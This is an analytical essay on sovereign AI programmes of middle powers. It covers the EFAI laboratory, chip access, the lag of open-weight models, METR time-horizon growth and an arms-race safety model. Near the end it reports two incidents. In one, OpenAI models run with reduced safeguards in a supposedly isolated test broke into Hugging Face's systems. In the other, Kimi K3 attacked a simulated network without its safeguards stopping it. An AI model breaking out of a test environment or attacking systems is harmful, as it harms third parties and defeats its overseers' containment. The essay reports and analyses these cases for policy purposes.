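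The Gulf states show why joining Pax Silica is attractive. The UAE received much easier access to chips in July 2026, six months after it joined. Its investments in American companies and its existing agreements may explain this better than its membership does, but other governments will notice that the easier access came after it joined.

However, Pax Silica membership did not protect countries from the June directive, which cut off Japan and Britain along with everyone else. Membership can improve a country's access to hardware but does not guarantee access to the best models, so a government has reason both to sign the declaration and to pay for a laboratory.

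If the laboratory grew large enough to compete, its members might need several million American chips and be tempted by Leicht's idea of withholding ASML's machines to get them. Pax Silica is designed to keep such supplies flowing among partners. A government in Pax Silica could still threaten to withhold them, but it would be breaking with the group it relied on for chips. This conflict would be especially sharp for the Netherlands, a founder of EFAI and the home of ASML.

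## Whether these programmes change what the leading developers do

EFAI could satisfy all seven of its governments and train useful models without changing anything at OpenAI or Anthropic. A programme's effect on the frontier is the difference between the frontier as it is and as it would have been without the programme. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to come from changes at the leading developers that other causes don't explain.

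| Change | What would tie it to a sovereign programme | Likeliest other cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new rival reaches the frontier | It could not have replaced the public money or chips | Private investors would have paid anyway |
| Researchers leave the leaders | They join the programme and stay, and the leaders can't replace them | Ordinary moves between employers |
| Prices fall | The leaders cut prices after losing customers to a sovereign model | Cheaper inference and competition among the leaders |
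| The leaders release more open-weight models | They name a sovereign model as a reason | Chinese open-weight models |
| Access terms improve | Countries with programmes get better terms than similar countries without | Investment, military ties or lobbying by the developers |

An announcement is weak evidence of a programme's effect because it moves no chips, researchers or customers. A price cut is also hard to attribute to a programme, even when the timing fits. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so a leading developer that cut its prices a month after a Korean launch would very probably have cut them anyway.

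### Direct competition

A sovereign model could take customers from the leading developers and force them to charge less or offer more. No sovereign model has yet come close enough to the frontier to test this, but Chinese models have.

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. Within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Evidence that a rival's release influenced a leading developer is rarely much stronger than this, since Altman changed position in public just after R1 came out.

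The commercial pressure came later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. It also says that the American companies are giving customers extra usage to keep them, and that investors worry models will become a commodity with thin margins.

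Prices still differ widely, however. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, although GLM-5.2 did better in one test of web design. If the leading developers can charge eleven times as much as a rival a few months behind, a sovereign model that is years behind will put little pressure on them.

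Leicht sees no business case for being second-best and points to xAI, which now rents out its compute to Anthropic. Both xAI and Meta have had far more compute than any middle power. Their difficulties suggest that a well-funded newcomer could get close to the frontier without changing what the leaders charge.

### Published research that the leaders can use

Public research in middle powers has changed the frontier before. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal with support from Canadian public research bodies, published a translation system that learned which words of a sentence to give the most weight at each step. Three years later, Google researchers built the transformer around this mechanism, called attention, and every leading developer now depends on it.

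Such work gave Canada a strong research community, but the largest companies that grew from it are American. A programme that publishes a better training method could therefore both speed up progress at the frontier and increase concentration.

A public laboratory that publishes everything will be sharing its findings with companies that tell it almost nothing. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

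Publishing research openly is unlikely to help a government weaken the leading developers' position, but there is still a good case for it. Hospitals, universities and small companies also benefit, and other middle powers can build on the work.

### Public demand that enriches suppliers

Sovereign programmes increasingly buy hardware. CNAS found that infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. Nvidia expected more than $20 billion of revenue from sovereign AI in its 2026 financial year, roughly a tenth of its total. It has also invested in OpenAI and agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Some of the money governments spend to reduce their dependence on the leading developers could therefore reach those developers through Nvidia.

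Sovereign programmes probably have little effect on the leading developers while chips are scarce, since Nvidia would otherwise have sold most of those chips to somebody else. The leaders gain much more clearly where they are tenants of a sovereign data centre, as OpenAI is due to be in Abu Dhabi.

Free models bring the leading developers no direct revenue, but they can create habits. According to CNAS, three-fifths of the foreign models that governments adapt are American. Engineers who have spent two years on Google's Gemma may find it easier to buy Google's paid models next. The habit is not very strong, though, since Egypt, Singapore, Thailand and Uganda all now have projects built on Alibaba's Qwen.

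### Bargaining power over access

A country can refuse a bad offer from a frontier developer if it has a good alternative. Suppose a frontier model is worth €100 million a year to a ministry and its best alternative is worth €60 million. Ignoring running costs, the ministry will pay up to €40 million for the frontier model. A sovereign model worth €70 million would lower that limit to €30 million. But if the ministry can download a Chinese model worth €80 million, the limit is already €20 million and the sovereign model doesn't lower it further.

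A weak national model adds bargaining power only where the buyer won't use a Chinese model, for example in defence, or if developers stop releasing good open-weight models.

The June 2026 directive, in which Washington cut off access to Fable 5, allows a rough comparison between countries with and without national models. South Korea had several and many other countries had none, but they all lost access on the same day and regained it on the same day. According to Leicht, Washington never seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, there was no negotiation in which South Korea could have used its models to get better terms.

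The programmes may have more influence on the American debate afterwards. CNAS, a think tank, recommends that Washington stop expecting allies to adopt American AI at every level, and make access "more predictable, transparent, and reliable" so that they build with American technology instead of avoiding it. If the US government followed this recommendation and gave sovereign programmes as the reason, that would be the best evidence so far for the bargaining channel.

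Countries might get better terms by making a larger threat, such as building a frontier model together, even if they never carried it out. Leicht expects that if a coalition tried to build one, the United States would lure away individual members, for instance by offering Britain data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Britain could then gain from a coalition it never joined, but the remaining members would be worse off.

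Governments can also gain leverage through regulation, which does not require a national model, but regulation is still weak in most places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the provisions it examined were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

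Experts disagree about whether even the EU's rules change frontier models. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more documentation for European customers. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and maintaining a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so companies that sign may follow the code worldwide. In both cases, the EU's influence comes from the size of its market, and a gigafactory adds little to that influence.

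### Pressure to move faster

A new competitor may also make the leaders hurry. Altman welcomed R1 as a competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later the company released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, and let free users try it. OpenAI had planned since December to release the model around then, so R1 probably influenced the decision to give free users access more than it influenced the release date.

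*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races to build artificial general intelligence makes its opponents more likely to race too. The paper says that supporters of racing overlook this effect and overestimate the benefits of winning when they treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding up whatever the other does.

There is no good evidence that a middle power's programme has made the leading developers move faster. American companies and politicians who want to go faster usually cite China or one another. A laboratory with 11,400 GPUs gives them no new reason to hurry, though a $500 billion coalition might.

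### How three Chinese developers approached the frontier

China is the only country besides the United States whose developers have come close to the frontier and stayed there. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had different kinds of funding, but none began as a government programme.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began in October 2022. The fund's profits paid for research, so DeepSeek could work for its first two years without outside investors or a popular product. Alibaba, a large shopping and cloud company, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. It has given away many Qwen models, partly because people who use them may then rent its cloud. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of these models, according to 凤凰网. Moonshot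 relied on venture capital, much of it from Alibaba.

DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, makes a striking comparison with South Korea's A.X K1.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Parameters, total and per token | 671 billion, 37 billion | 519 billion, 33 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million (H800) | 1.8–2.7 million (H200) |
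| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

The final training runs of DeepSeek's V3 and SK Telecom's A.X K1 were of similar size, yet V3 came close to the best American models of its day and A.X K1, a year later, did not. The size of the final run was therefore not what held SK Telecom back. DeepSeek had started earlier, its team had already trained several generations of models, and it had thousands of chips for experiments. Leicht calls the well-known cost figures for such Chinese models wildly misleading because they leave out experiments and the compute used by a developer's own AI agents.

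The Chinese companies recruited most of their researchers in China, which has many graduates and several competing employers, so people can learn from a training run at one company and take that experience to the next. A middle power with a single national champion can't easily reproduce these conditions.

Chip restrictions gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use its chips efficiently, but they probably also limited how far it got. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections, which Nvidia made for China until the United States banned that as well in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, and redesigned the model to need less memory. Every developer wants more from its chips, even without restrictions, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on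 advanced chips, not money.

The Chinese state's role was mainly indirect. It subsidises chipmakers, educates engineers and keeps a large home market in which ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available. It can also hinder developers, as when officials discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the US still allowed them to buy.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on large numbers of Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, their closeness to the frontier depends partly on continued access to the leading companies' models.

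### The current gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
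|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows no steady fall in the lag, since Meta's 2024 model was almost as close as Moonshot's latest. The leading developers may also have had private models at these levels earlier, so the true lag is probably longer.

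Having enough chips does not seem to be sufficient to keep up with the frontier. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute in the world, but its open-weight model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

Other estimates are in the same range. Hugging Face puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months on long software tasks. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

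### What middle powers can take from China

DeepSeek published how it trained V3 and R1, so a laboratory in Seoul or Paris can reuse much of the technical method and start from designs known to work. It can also copy DeepSeek's organisation, which has a few hundred people at most, one large cluster and a backer who accepts several years without profit. EFAI is a non-profit, and its planned total of about 11,400 GPUs is slightly larger than High-Flyer's early stock of chips. But its compute is spread across several countries' machines, and frontier training runs have grown enormously since 2022.

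China's home market is much harder to copy. A Korean or German developer has to compete with ChatGPT from its first day, and its customers would suffer if the government shut ChatGPT out. China also has about three times as much compute as the G7 countries other than the United States combined, according to the October 2025 figures that Abecassis and colleagues use.

China's open-weight models leave later programmes less room to influence the leading developers, because they already put pressure on the leaders' prices and give every country a fallback. A European model as good as Kimi would give cautious buyers a more trustworthy choice, but it would add much less pressure than Kimi did. This would change if China's developers stopped publishing their weights or the United States made them hard to use. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and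 decided against it.

### Eighteen months and a factor of 32

A consortium that wins a gigafactory contract has 18 months to open the site. The frontier moves a long way in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November, found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a programme waits T months between funding and its first training run, and the doubling time is d months, the frontier's task length grows in the meantime by a factor of

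2^(T/d)

The best public models can now do tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. Five doublings in eighteen months would multiply that by 32, so a programme funded today would start training when the leaders' models could do tasks of 864 hours, about five months of a person's work. The training run would take most of another doubling period.

METR calls this task length the time horizon. To measure it, METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. A model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

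The doubling time is much better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. Growth would be six- to eightfold at the slower rate METR found for earlier years, one doubling every six to seven months.

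None of this makes the models of mid-2028 "32 times better". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from tasks of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 50% success rate is also too low for work that is hard to check. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ between kinds of work, and that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In the same note, METR called it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months, because its tasks are self-contained and a person's five-month project usually involves other people.

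The limits are most evident in tasks without a clear right answer. When models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from two leading developers. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. The factor of 32 is therefore a reasonable guide to well-defined software work but probably too high for research as a whole.

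A new laboratory can use whatever others have published by the time it starts. If open-weight models stay 4.4 months behind the best closed models, and time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people) grow at METR's new rate, the open-weight horizon will be a bit less than half the closed one, whatever the absolute numbers are. Any government can use those open-weight models for the price of the chips to run them. A programme that takes 18 months to begin has to beat the open-weight models available when it starts, which will be far better than the ones its founders compared themselves with.

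Waiting could become a greater disadvantage if AI progress speeds up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, before the first gigafactory opens. Their forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR's evidence on judgement suggests that the last part of research may take longer to automate. But a government can see the value of renting a cluster now, instead of waiting to build one, without accepting the forecast.

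### When more competitors raise the risk

This section has so far treated a change in what the leading developers do as a success. But some researchers worry that a new competitor would succeed and make AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

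Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if that is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as µ rises, because a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

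The results differ when teams know more. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams make disaster more likely in most cases. The exception is the middle row at µ = 5, where only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

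Today's developers see one another's released models and benchmark scores, so the bottom row is probably the closest to reality. In that case, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. A newcomer 0.1 behind the leader would lower it to 0.2, but a newcomer in third place or lower would not affect it.

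In the model, a laboratory the size of EFAI would not affect the leaders' choices, but a coalition of middle powers that drew level with them would make them less careful and so increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to lower the risk. A joint laboratory might look like such a merger, but none of EFAI's seven governments had a frontier team to merge, so the laboratory could only add another team at the frontier.

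The race model makes strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, no regulator can punish carelessness, and taking precautions always slows a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that it also assumes a disaster would be equally bad for every firm. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can lose customers after a failure that leaves their competitors unharmed. This gives them a reason to be careful that the race model leaves out.

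In a later model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race as if there were no danger when a catastrophe would hit all of them and they lose a lot by coming second. A country that holds back would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so caution protects it only if others are cautious too.

### The danger of a few unchecked developers

Keeping the number of developers small has its own risks. A handful of companies, or the government that controls them, could decide what billions of people can ask an AI to do, and their mistakes would affect everyone at once. Abecassis and colleagues think the market tends towards monopoly, because a frontier model costs a lot to develop and little to serve to one more customer. They want a joint programme partly so that more countries have a say in how the technology develops.

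Having few developers has not prevented accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, and argue against saying the models had "gone rogue".

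Outsiders can check leading developers without training frontier models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute does this with far less compute than training a frontier model takes. But both the institute and METR depend on what the companies let them see, and METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its conclusions about Anthropic. A public laboratory that trained large models itself would know better what to ask for and could try to reproduce some results. This seems a stronger safety argument for EFAI than the hope of overtaking the leading developers.

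The history of the leading developers casts doubt on supporters' claim that a public laboratory could also put safety first, since it has no product to sell. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity, and its 2018 charter offered to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Both are now among the fastest competitors in AI. They needed money and chips to stay at the frontier. A public laboratory would need them too, and would have to get them from ministers who want results before an election and perhaps from defence ministries.

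Open publication would worsen the dilemma. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. If a sovereign laboratory reached the frontier, publishing its weights would give anyone access to stronger hacking abilities, but keeping them secret would cause it to lose much of its claim to openness.

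A laboratory could avoid most of this conflict by working on safety methods that barely slow development. In the race model, a team gives up precautions because they slow it down, so a precaution that slows it less should survive competition better. The leading developers would have good reason to copy such a method, and in this case their free use of public research would be welcome. EFAI's computing hours would be enough to test a method on dozens of models the size of A.X K1, although the leading developers would still have to test whether it works in training runs hundreds of times larger.
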